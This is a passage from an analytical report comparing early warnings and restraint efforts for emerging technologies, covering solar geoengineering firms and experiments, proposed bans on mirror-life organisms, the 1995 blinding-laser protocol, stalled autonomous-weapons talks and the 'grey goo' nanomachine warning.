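Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust Solutions in March 2023. Its total funding was still $75 million in September 2026, including a $60 million round from October 2025, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). By comparison, the Salata Institute puts worldwide funding for solar geoengineering research from 2008 to 2021 at about $95 million. Harvard's programme, which included SCoPEx, had $16.2 million, according to C2G (2023), a climate governance initiative.

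Stardust hopes to sell governments a complete system of particles, dispersal equipment and monitoring. Until May 2026, it made outside scientists sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company then released six papers describing spheres, half a micrometre across, of amorphous silica, a common food additive. In 2023, Stardust had pitched investors a plan for full-scale deployment as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. It now says the pitch is out of date.

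The technology looks further off than that date suggests. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, David Keith of the University of Chicago, a longtime supporter of research in this field, praises some of the chemistry. But he judges the dispersal method a few orders of magnitude short of what deployment would need. Ali Akherati of Reflective, a non-profit research group, notes that Stardust measured its particles' chemistry at room temperature. In the stratosphere, sulphuric acid would condense on the particles and give them much the same surface as the sulphate droplets they are meant to improve on.

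Stardust has also written its own rules. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, proposed safety and controllability requirements for any such system. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering replied in *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* that the firm had spent years working largely in secret. Talati, who runs the alliance, told Hiar that a company cannot set its own safety standards and then certify that it meets them. The objection holds even if the requirements are good, because nobody outside the company can enforce them.

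A much smaller firm, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. By 2025 it had released about a tenth of a tonne, far too little to affect the climate.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest public programme, spending £56.8 million to find out whether cooling the climate could ever be feasible and safe. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) repeated that figure in November. By Erbach's conversions, it equals €66 million, compared with the €64 million Stardust has raised in total. Five of the first 21 projects, which ARIA announced in May 2025, included outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon will carry mineral dust to a height of 15–22 km, expose it to the air and bring it back for analysis. ARIA requires a public environmental assessment and consultation with people nearby. It forbids toxic releases and requires that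 any effects disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible.

### Did restraint keep deployment off the table?

No country promotes large-scale use of solar geoengineering, and nobody has attempted it. Supporters of restraint can point to the 2010 decision and decades of stigma, but there is little sign that anyone would have gone ahead without them. The necessary aircraft do not exist, and no government has announced that it wants them. A lone actor would also face opposition from stronger ones. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) describes research that found rogue players unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China could stop someone if they wanted to.

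A better argument is that restraint delayed the capability. Erbach cites an estimate that solar geoengineering receives less than 0.1 per cent of all funding for climate research. Most of that money has gone into studying possible effects, and little into hardware. The Salata Institute attributes the slow pace to concern about the risks. If governments had started developing aircraft for solar geoengineering in 2010, they might have them by now. This delay may be the warnings' main achievement, but governments also had no pressing reason to pay for such aircraft, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the warnings caused.

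Neither argument helps much in predicting the future, because nobody has yet tested the restraint. A government facing a run of deadly heatwaves might well ignore a non-binding decision from 2010.

### Did it stop the wrong research?

Talati and others worry that opposition has fallen on the most open research. Harvard announced its plans years ahead, named its materials and set up a committee, which gave opponents time to organise. The company Stardust did not disclose its outdoor activity until Politico obtained its 2023 investor pitch, which mentioned low-altitude experiments with "test particles". According to SRM360's *Stardust*, the company said these were equipment checks using commercial materials such as the white smoke from air shows. Talati reports that some scientists now wonder whether they too should be less open.

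The contrast does not show that the cancellations caused the private work. Stardust's founders wanted to sell a product to governments, which SCoPEx never offered, and they started their company a year before Harvard ended SCoPEx. Quentin Scott, a climate campaigner who commented on the company's papers for SRM360, blames the federal government for not funding research, an explanation that fits at least as well as the cancellations do.

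Some of the cancelled projects were not fully open, either. The Alameda experiment ended largely because the city had not known its full scope, and SPICE ended over a private financial interest. Of the three, only SCoPEx fits the complaint well, though its committee was not formed until five years after the proposal.

The complaint has also weakened since 2025. ARIA's programme has more than three times the budget that Harvard's had, and it includes the kind of outdoor work that opponents had stopped elsewhere. Stardust has published some of its science and reportedly has no current plans for outdoor tests, so criticism may be affecting private work too. Still, ARIA oversees only what it funds, and nobody can compel Stardust to follow similar rules. If the campaign against public funding succeeded, it would end the more accountable of the two programmes and leave the less accountable one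 running, unless governments also restricted private work.

### Does research lead to deployment?

Opponents of outdoor research argue that experiments need aircraft and particles, and that once these exist, some government or company will probably use them. The company Stardust illustrates this concern, since its investors will earn little unless governments buy its system. The French Academy of Sciences opposes research aimed specifically at solar geoengineering because it might make the idea seem normal.

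Supporters of research answer that a desperate country might deploy anyway, and would do more damage if nobody understood what it was doing. Both sides could be right, because research might double the chance of deployment and still reduce the expected harm, provided it more than halved the harm a deployment would do. Nobody has good estimates of either effect. Six decades of papers have not led to deployment, but that history is of limited help because the opponents' argument is about hardware, and nearly all the work so far has been theory and computer modelling.

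People also disagree about what small experiments could show. *Precaution means non-use* (2026), from the University of Amsterdam, summarises a paper in which Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argue that any programme able to show the technology was safe would have to impose the risks it was meant to assess. Co-author Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist, says that only full-scale deployment could reveal the effects on the climate and ecosystems. The group concludes that precaution rules out all outdoor experiments, but not ordinary atmospheric research.

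Cramer is right about regional rainfall, because a small release would change it by far less than the weather does. Other questions concern smaller scales. Nobody knows exactly what would happen to sulphur dioxide coming out of an aircraft, and Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* points out that present forecasts rest on models and observations of volcanic eruptions. If the droplets it forms grew too large, for example, they would reflect less sunlight and fall sooner. Small tests could therefore help to rule the method out. Passing them would not show that the method was safe, but politicians might wrongly assume that it did.

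*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) proposes organising research around a decision on whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection responsibly. Reflective's plan has 45 research activities. An explicit decision point would answer part of the opponents' case, but only if the funders would accept "no" as a result.

### How small is small enough?

The European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommend a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor experiments, while allowing small, controlled ones under the right conditions. This would put a clearer version of the 2010 exemption into practice. Unlike the results of a flu experiment, the mass of a release is something researchers can state in advance and inspectors can check. The quantities involved are also very far apart:

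| Release | Mass | Compared with Pinatubo |
|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx, as planned | A few kilograms | About 1 part in 6 billion |
| Make Sunsets, total disclosed in 2025 | 0.1 tonnes | 1 part in 170 million |
| One flight in an experiment Reflective describes | 10 tonnes | 1 part in 1.7 million |
| Mount Pinatubo, 1991 | 17 million tonnes | 1 |

The 10-tonne flight comes from Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty in SAI*, which describes tracking a plume for weeks to see how its droplets grow. If cooling is roughly proportional to mass, one such flight would cool the world by about 0.0000003 °C. A thousand flights in a year would cool it by about 0.0003 °C, which nobody could detect.

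In *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, Gregory Nemet finds that plans for early deployment are about ten million times larger than the largest proposed experiments. A limit just above the size of those experiments would allow them and still be far below anything that could alter the climate. But scientists may also want to run tests between the two scales, which could teach them more but would also build up the capacity to deploy. Nemet therefore calls for "exit ramps", ways of ending a programme before it escalates.

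A limit only on the mass of material released would miss much of what people object to. SCoPEx's Swedish flight would have released nothing, but opponents fiercely objected to taking the first step outdoors. Stardust once planned to draw stratospheric air into a jet and test its particles inside, which would also have released nothing while advancing a commercial system. Make Sunsets' releases, which hardly anyone regards as science, would fall well below almost any limit.

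Governments may also exploit any vagueness in the rule. In three crisis simulations funded by ARIA, 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties negotiating over SAI. They never agreed on a framework, and players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. A numerical limit would leave governments less room to do this, provided it applied to each country's total releases for the year. Otherwise a government could split a large release into many small "experiments".

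In *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026) sort plausible experiments into three groups, rather than simply small and large: those feasible under present rules, those technically feasible but likely to cross regulatory thresholds, and distant ones that would need new institutions. The middle group is the hardest to govern, because its scientific value is high and the rules for it are underdeveloped. They want regulators to consider an experiment's purpose as well as its size. Regulation would then cover a commercial hardware test that releases nothing, but officials would have to judge intentions, which are much harder to check than the amount of material released.

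## Can a technology be banned before anyone has it?

Nobody has made a mirror organism, a living thing whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued against making one, and since then several funders, a UNESCO committee and the United States government have moved towards a ban. Governments have also tried to restrict two kinds of weapon early. In 1995 they agreed to outlaw blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle, but 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced binding rules. Mirror life is the only one of the three technologies that nobody can make yet. A ban on it looks feasible mainly because hardly anyone would lose by it.

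### Left- and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't turn one to match the other. Chemists call such molecules chiral. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that all known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones.

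Biological molecules work by fitting together, so their handedness matters, as a glove's does. A mirror protein should fit mirror molecules as well as the ordinary version fits ordinary ones. In theory, a cell with every molecule reversed would therefore work normally. Existing life could not evolve into such a cell, because evolution proceeds in small steps and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once.

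Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and of short stretches of DNA and RNA. The body has trouble breaking these molecules down and tends not to react against them, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs. The same properties would be dangerous in something that could multiply.

### What a mirror bacterium might do

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the fragments. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaches in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. Other animals and plants also use the handedness of molecules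 to recognise microbes, so mirror bacteria might infect an unusually wide range of species.

Outside the body, mirror bacteria would be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. Mirror bacteria would have difficulty using chiral nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and killing a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

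The evidence for these claims is uneven. Resistance to viruses follows fairly directly from how molecules fit together. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics seemed likely to work, but describes the evidence on immunity as less certain. Some researchers point out that glycans, the sugars that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks scientists could test the immune question fairly easily if someone paid for it. They would not need a mirror organism to do so.

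Containment would also be less reliable than it was for recombinant DNA. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a chemical not found in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it. Even the weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s proved hardier than their designers expected. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

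Adamala and colleagues put the capability at least a decade away, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. These estimates are judgements about current trends, and a breakthrough in building ordinary cells from scratch could shorten them.

### From research goal to warning

Scientists had already described the danger in 1992, when they wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and urged anyone planning to make them to think about this first. The warning does not seem to have deterred funders. Ireland recounts that as recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group hoping to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

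Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was among those working towards a mirror cell. According to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*, she stopped the year before the warning, after considering the risks. Most of her co-authors had also doubted at first that mirror bacteria could be a major danger. Their change of mind gives the warning some weight, since people rarely exaggerate the case against their own research. But it does not settle whether the bacteria would be that dangerous, and the same group examined the risks and raised the alarm.

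They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even weakened ones, unless compelling evidence showed that the dangers were not extraordinary. They asked funders not to support such work and governments to consider monitoring purchases of some mirror-image materials. John Glass, another co-author, said in 2025 that nearly everyone considered mirror life "a very, very bad idea". In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) contrasts this remark with the difficulty of preventing anyone from creating it.

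Several American funders have since said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that opposes mirror life until there is convincing evidence that the dangers would not be serious. The International Bioethics Committee at UNESCO called for a worldwide moratorium as a precaution, but it cannot enforce one.

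The strongest measure so far is a footnote in the United States Government's July 2026 policy, which brings "creation of mirror organisms" under the ban on federal funding for dangerous research. The ban covers only work that could have serious consequences for society, so a researcher might claim that a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium falls outside it. The footnote also omits the components that Adamala and colleagues want to control.

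At the end of the same month, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had "not yet articulated policy responses" to mirror life. The footnote made that claim slightly out of date, but it fell far short of the public strategy they had in mind.

### Where the line would fall

Nearly all the proposals try to separate mirror molecules, which are useful and cannot reproduce, from mirror cells, which could. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* describes the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating organisms as "extraordinarily high". The disagreement is about what lies between them:

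| Work | Has anyone done it? | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror molecules for drugs and research | Yes | Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions |
| A mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins | No | Disputed |
| A mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | No | Adamala and colleagues want to prevent it |
| A mirror organism | No | Almost everyone in the debate opposes it |

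A mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins much easier to manufacture. Fady told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if the makers never put it into a cell. People in medicine and biotechnology worry more about losing useful products. At a National Academies workshop in September 2025, one participant suggested the mirror ribosome as a possible red line, while others expected that going from a ribosome to a living cell would be technically very difficult. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the workshop's proceedings, also records a participant's view that it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk.

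Uncertainty about the danger of mirror bacteria matters less for a ban on the bacteria than for a ban on mirror ribosomes. Adamala and colleagues see few benefits in mirror bacteria, since chemists can make mirror molecules by other means. If they are right, even a small chance of an ecological disaster is reason enough not to create the bacteria. Banning mirror ribosomes might mean giving up valuable drugs, so that decision depends much more on whether the immune system would really fail to stop mirror bacteria, and on how much work it would take to make the bacteria once mirror ribosomes exist.

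Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, argued that a pause without criteria for ending it amounts to a disguised ban. In 2015, for example, the organisers of a summit on human genome editing advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", but never defined the term. Charo also recalled that some early bans on human cloning were so poorly defined that they covered ordinary laboratory work.

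The Asilomar statement on mirror life partly meets her first objection because it names the kind of evidence that would change the signatories' minds. It does not specify how convincing the evidence must be or who would judge it. But tests on mirror molecules could strengthen or weaken the case for the pause without anyone making a mirror organism, so the pause is easier to revisit than a complete ban on research.

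Others question who is setting the agenda. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, reports that mainstream public agencies paid for the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have backed much of the recent alarm. This pattern of funding is a reason to seek independent tests and a wider range of advisers, but it doesn't affect whether a mirror bacterium could evade an immune system. A participant asked how other countries could make the few able to do this research keep their promises. Two speakers answered that agreements such as the one phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals had lasted because their members benefited broadly.

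### Prevention without a second chance

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, argues that prevention must come before the first organism is created, because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. The recombinant DNA guidelines began strict and loosened as scientists gained experience. The same approach could fail with mirror life, because the experiment that showed how dangerous it is could itself cause the disaster.

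Kalra and colleagues also think there would be few reliable early warning signs. This seems too pessimistic for open research, since other scientists would notice a published mirror ribosome or genome. The claim is more convincing for a laboratory working in secret, or for the last steps, which might follow quickly once the parts exist. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults feel it is too early to act. She asked what signs would show them that it no longer was, and she wants someone to be responsible for watching for those signs.

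Kalra and colleagues recommend working with China and other scientific powers instead of building a bloc of allies, because a bloc might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They want American officials to start slow measures, such as treaties and legislation, at the same time as quicker ones. They also want the officials to promise not to develop mirror life, even if they suspect another country of doing so. The United States would give up little by making that promise, since a second mirror organism would not protect it from the first.

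### The ban on blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed that an international Red Cross conference declare the use of lasers against people illegal. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to find out whether manufacturers were likely to produce the weapons and how the weapons would affect people. One meeting compared battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban said it was better to blind soldiers than to kill them.

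Countries adopted the ban on 13 October 1995 as an addition to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also forbids transferring them to anyone. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and disable optical equipment, provided they take all feasible precautions against blinding people. The protocol does not cover blindness that these uses cause incidentally.

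Nine months earlier, the United States had been the only country at a preparatory meeting to oppose any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits" (Laser Focus World, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*).

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, with a sales leaflet that mentioned injuring enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted system for disabling enemy optics that could also permanently blind a person from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these developments looked discouraging but ended the indifference of governments that had thought blinding lasers were a distant prospect.

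Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind and would support negotiations, but it stressed that other lasers were vital to its forces. The Pentagon's wording shaped the final definition. China, whose position had been unclear, joined the negotiations, and in October the Pentagon stopped the rifle programme.

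Public pressure evidently helped, but the exemptions were probably necessary. The United States had objected mainly to losing useful lasers, which the protocol allowed it to keep.

Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield. But the capability already existed. The American system had gone through testing years earlier, and both products could blind people. The true early warning, in 1986, failed because most governments did not believe it.

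The same conference was mainly supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines, but according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, delegates completed only the laser protocol. Landmines were already in wide use, so stricter rules would have required armies to change what they were doing.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Countries have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for 13 years. Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (October 2026) that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on these weapons. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian diplomat due to chair the CCW committee proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

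The convention's members met in Geneva the following month, and any of them could block a decision. Early on 21 November, the 128 parties agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Most countries favoured a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant.

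NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries may propose either binding or optional rules. The parties have not settled which weapons the rules would forbid. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the coming work should separate weapons that international humanitarian law prohibits from those it allows under regulation. All parties must again consent to the final text.

Some negotiators argued that a weak agreement was better than none. Campaigners replied that autonomous weapons technology is already on the battlefield, so two more years of talks will give armies more time to grow dependent on it. Both are right, and the agreement is better understood as a way to keep the talks going than as an early restriction.

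### Lines, losses and armies

The laser negotiators agreed on a workable limit for the ban only after arguing over the word "specifically". The American delegation took "specifically designed" to cover weapons with blinding as one of several functions. France thought "specifically" meant "exclusively", while Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded them to write the American meaning into the text. The protocol does not directly address lasers aimed at binoculars, which would leave the binoculars unharmed but blind the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could fairly call this blinding incidental.

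A mirror organism is easier to define than an autonomous weapon because handedness is a physical property and does not depend on the maker's intentions. Autonomy comes in degrees. One weapon may follow a target that a soldier has chosen, while another searches an area and selects its own targets, and many designs fall in between.

The benefits are just as unequal. Armies gave up one use of lasers and kept the valuable ones, and biologists could give up mirror cells while keeping mirror molecules. Countries that expect to win battles with autonomous weapons have no similarly small concession to make. Military interest alone need not prevent a ban. Blinding lasers were banned even though both the United States and China had them ready for sale or purchase, but neither country had built its forces around them.

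Mirror life should have little appeal as a weapon because it could destroy its owner's crops and population, but Kalra and colleagues worry that some government might believe it could control the organism. They therefore advise American officials to avoid statements that could make mirror life sound strategically valuable. Public warnings carry some of this risk too, because potential attackers as well as funders learn from them how destructive the organism might be.

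A mirror-life ban would have to cover manufacture, unlike the laser protocol, which forbids only use and transfer. Ten countries wanted the protocol to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Banning only the use of mirror bacteria would be nearly useless, because an accident could release them from the laboratory that made them. The ban would probably have to cover some of their components as well. Researchers at RAND have suggested using the Biological Weapons Convention, but Charo warned the National Academies workshop that this treaty has only limited means of checking compliance.

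There may also be less time to negotiate a ban than it seems. The laser protocol took nine years from first proposal to adoption, and it still needed the consent of 20 countries to take effect. At that pace, a mirror-life treaty first proposed at the end of 2026 would be adopted in late 2035. The 2024 estimate that mirror life was "at least a decade" away means it could arrive as early as late 2034.

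## Why did some early warnings work and others fail?

No single feature separates the warnings that worked from those that failed. Restraint was most likely to hold when the people who could have broken it gave up little by complying, but there are exceptions, and too few cases to prove the pattern. The table compares the cases and also includes the warning about self-replicating nanomachines, which do not exist yet.

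| Case | Distance from the capability | Number of actors | Benefit given up | Clarity of the line | Control points | Rivalry | Rule for ending the restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Mechanism known | Two leading teams, four countries | Prompt publication | Clear | Journals, if all cooperated | Germany; competing laboratories | None | Rejected in Paris; collapsed within weeks |
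| Fission secrecy, 1940 | Some parts demonstrated | American physicists and editors | Prompt publication | Judged paper by paper | American journals | Germany | Later publication with original dates | Heeded; held; effect on Germany doubtful |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Already feasible | One small field | Months of promising experiments | Clear | Peer pressure, then NIH funding | Scientific competitors only | A conference, then regular revision | Heeded; held; little risk to reduce |
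| Gain-of-function research, from 2012 | Already feasible | Dozens of American projects, others abroad | Disputed | Poor | Government funding | No feared enemy | Usually a new policy | Heeded repeatedly; rules unstable; effect on risk unknown |
| Solar geoengineering | Mechanism known | A few programmes and firms | Possible future cooling | Clear for deployment, poor for experiments | Public funding, local permission | Little so far | An adequate scientific basis | Some experiments stopped; restraint on use untested |
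| Mirror life, from 2024 | Parts demonstrated | Few laboratories | Little for cells, more for components | Clear for organisms, disputed for components | Funders, perhaps suppliers | Little so far | Convincing evidence of safety | Several funders heeded it; too early to judge |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Weapons ready for sale | Few known makers | One use of lasers | Workable, after argument | Treaty | United States and China | None | Heeded late; ban adopted |
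| Autonomous weapons | Early forms in use | 128 treaty parties | Large military advantages | Poor | None; any party can block a text | Strong | Undecided | No binding rule after 13 years |
| Self-replicating nanomachines, from 1986 | Idea only | Nobody able to build one | Nothing or a whole field, depending on the line | Clear if narrow | Public funding | Little | None | Broad call ignored; narrow rule untested |

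### What counts as working?

A warning can work in three senses: people heed it, the restraint holds, or the risk falls. Warnings often succeed in one sense but not another. The recombinant DNA pause and the secrecy of 1940 both held, but the first addressed almost no risk and the second probably did little to slow Germany. The warning about blinding lasers came closest to succeeding in all three senses, since the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted system.

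Grace draws a similar distinction between immediate and ultimate goals in her study of Asilomar. The main actions there mostly achieved their immediate goals, but she notes that this is perhaps to be expected, since she chose them in hindsight for their importance. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, add that one celebrated result, avoiding strict government regulation, was a success from the scientists' point of view. Explanations of why warnings "worked" mostly explain success in the first two senses, because nobody can observe the third directly.

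### Six explanations and their counterexamples

Warnings from respected insiders have done better within science than outside it. American physicists accepted Gregory Breit's secrecy plan a year after French physicists had rejected a similar proposal by two refugees. Three of the five organisers of Asilomar went on to win Nobel Prizes, and several scientists who wrote the mirror-life warning had worked towards a mirror cell. Outside science, thousands of AI and robotics researchers have signed open letters against autonomous weapons, but governments still have no binding rule. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded even though its early sponsors were not weapons designers. Eminent scientists took opposite sides on gain-of-function research, so their standing did little to settle the debate. Prestige can also end restraint. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*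 (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that papers on solar geoengineering increased more than twentyfold in the two years after Paul Crutzen's article broke the taboo on the subject.

Enforcement by funders or journals helps to explain the secrecy of 1940 and the long life of the recombinant DNA guidelines. It cannot explain the 1974 moratorium, which everyone observed although nobody could enforce it. Nor does the power to enforce rules guarantee that they will be stable. The American government paid for much of the gain-of-function research and could stop it, yet the rules kept changing, partly because officials could change them so easily. Controls also fail when people can go round them, as Joliot did by publishing in 1939 and Stardust did by raising private money for solar geoengineering. Weapons have hardly any equivalent controls, because the governments that would enforce a rule also buy the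 weapons. If enforcement matters, mirror life should be easier to control as long as the work depends on a few public and charitable funders.

A clear line also helps, because people can see who has crossed it. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the laser ban had one. Gain-of-function research and autonomous weapons don't, and the rules for them have run into the most trouble. For solar geoengineering and mirror life, people argue mostly about intermediate cases, such as small experiments and mirror ribosomes. But the fission pact of 1939 collapsed even though anybody could recognise a paper about fission neutrons. In 1940 the line was vaguer, and a trusted committee made up for this by judging each paper. Since 2019, campaigners against autonomous weapons have put more weight on a duty to keep weapons under human control, which requires defining "control" rather than a class of machines.

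How much people had to give up fits the cases better than any of these explanations. The losses were small for lasers and for fission papers in 1940, and would be small for mirror cells, but some armies would lose a lot by giving up autonomous weapons. Yet the 1939 pact would only have delayed publication, and the French still refused. Landmines are also an exception, because armies had relied on them for decades when a large group of governments banned them in 1997, although China, India and Russia stayed out. Recombinant DNA fits poorly too, since the biologists postponed experiments they badly wanted to do, though they expected to be able to do most of them within a year or so.

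Rivalry obstructs the talks on autonomous weapons, but in 1940 fear of Germany led American physicists to keep their results secret. Fear of a rival should encourage secrecy, because secrecy denies the rival a result, and discourage giving up a weapon, because that weakens only the side that does it. Yet China and the United States both agreed to ban blinding lasers even though products were ready. The absence of a feared enemy helped with recombinant DNA, and perhaps with mirror life and solar geoengineering, but it did not keep the rules for gain-of-function research stable.

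The last explanation is that people accept restraint more readily if they can relax it as evidence comes in. The recombinant DNA guidelines allowed for this and Breit promised eventual publication, while the 1939 plan had no rule for ending the restraint. But the laser protocol, the clearest success among the weapons cases, has no such rule either. People may accept a permanent rule when they lose little by it. Gain-of-function policy shows that flexibility is not enough, because officials rewrote the rules without first agreeing on the size of the risk. The 2010 decision on geoengineering sets a condition for ending the restraint, but there is no agreed test for whether it has been met.

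Success seems to have depended on both what a restraint required people to give up and who could refuse it. One team in Paris could block the 1939 pact to withhold fission research, while a year later Breit needed only American journal editors to cooperate. Negotiators won over the main opponent of a ban on blinding lasers by exempting the lasers it valued. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text on autonomous weapons. The governments that banned landmines avoided this problem by negotiating outside the convention, where a two-thirds majority could decide. More campaigning does not seem to overcome these obstacles. The laser ban had less organised support than the campaign against autonomous weapons, which had 160 member organisations by 2020.

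This combined explanation can come close to being circular, because we often learn what people were willing to give up only by seeing what they gave up. To test it properly, someone would have to estimate what people would have to give up, and list the possible vetoes, before the negotiations ended. This is still possible for mirror life and autonomous weapons.

### What so few cases can show

Each of the six explanations can be true or false of a given case, which allows 64 combinations, but the table has only nine rows, and two of them concern the same physicists a year apart. Several explanations will therefore fit about equally well, and choosing one or two cases differently could change the ranking. The cases also influenced one another. Blue and Hogan describe how organisers used Asilomar as a model for later meetings on geoengineering, synthetic biology and human gene editing.

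Further study of the same history does not solve this problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some of them warn that they have a sample of one, a possibly biased record and no way to rerun events. These works can correct details and suggest mechanisms, but they are not 43 independent tests because they all draw on the same history.

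Successful prevention is harder still to judge. Suppose that a technology left alone has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that a precaution is equally likely to remove the danger completely or do nothing. If no disaster follows, the probability that the precaution works rises only from 50 to about 53 per cent, because a disaster was unlikely anyway. For the same reason, the clean record of recombinant DNA research is weak evidence that the precautions worked, even before considering what biologists later learned about the organisms.

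The table also provides less evidence than it seems to about warnings issued before a capability exists, because its clearest successes, the recombinant DNA pause and the laser ban, came when the capability already existed. The restraints on solar geoengineering and mirror life have not yet been tested against anyone able to deploy the technology.

There is still an argument for acting early. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because by the time a technology spreads, the designs and skills exist and its benefits are obvious. This seems right about enforcement, but it leaves out that people are least likely to believe a warning at that same early stage.

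### A warning about machines that never came

Histories of early warnings tend to start from technologies that were later built, which makes the people who gave the warnings look like better forecasters than they were. Self-replicating nanomachines help to correct this impression, because nobody can build them still, forty years after the engineer K. Eric Drexler wrote about them in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if they escaped and fed on natural materials, they could multiply until they destroyed the living world, an outcome people came to call "grey goo".

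In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about self-replicating nanomachines, along with AI and genetic engineering. He thought that no shield against such technologies would work, and wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", meaning limits on developing technologies that are too dangerous. Governments did not follow his advice. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative at about the same time and has since spent tens of billions of dollars on it, nearly all on materials, electronics and medicine unrelated to self-replicating machines.

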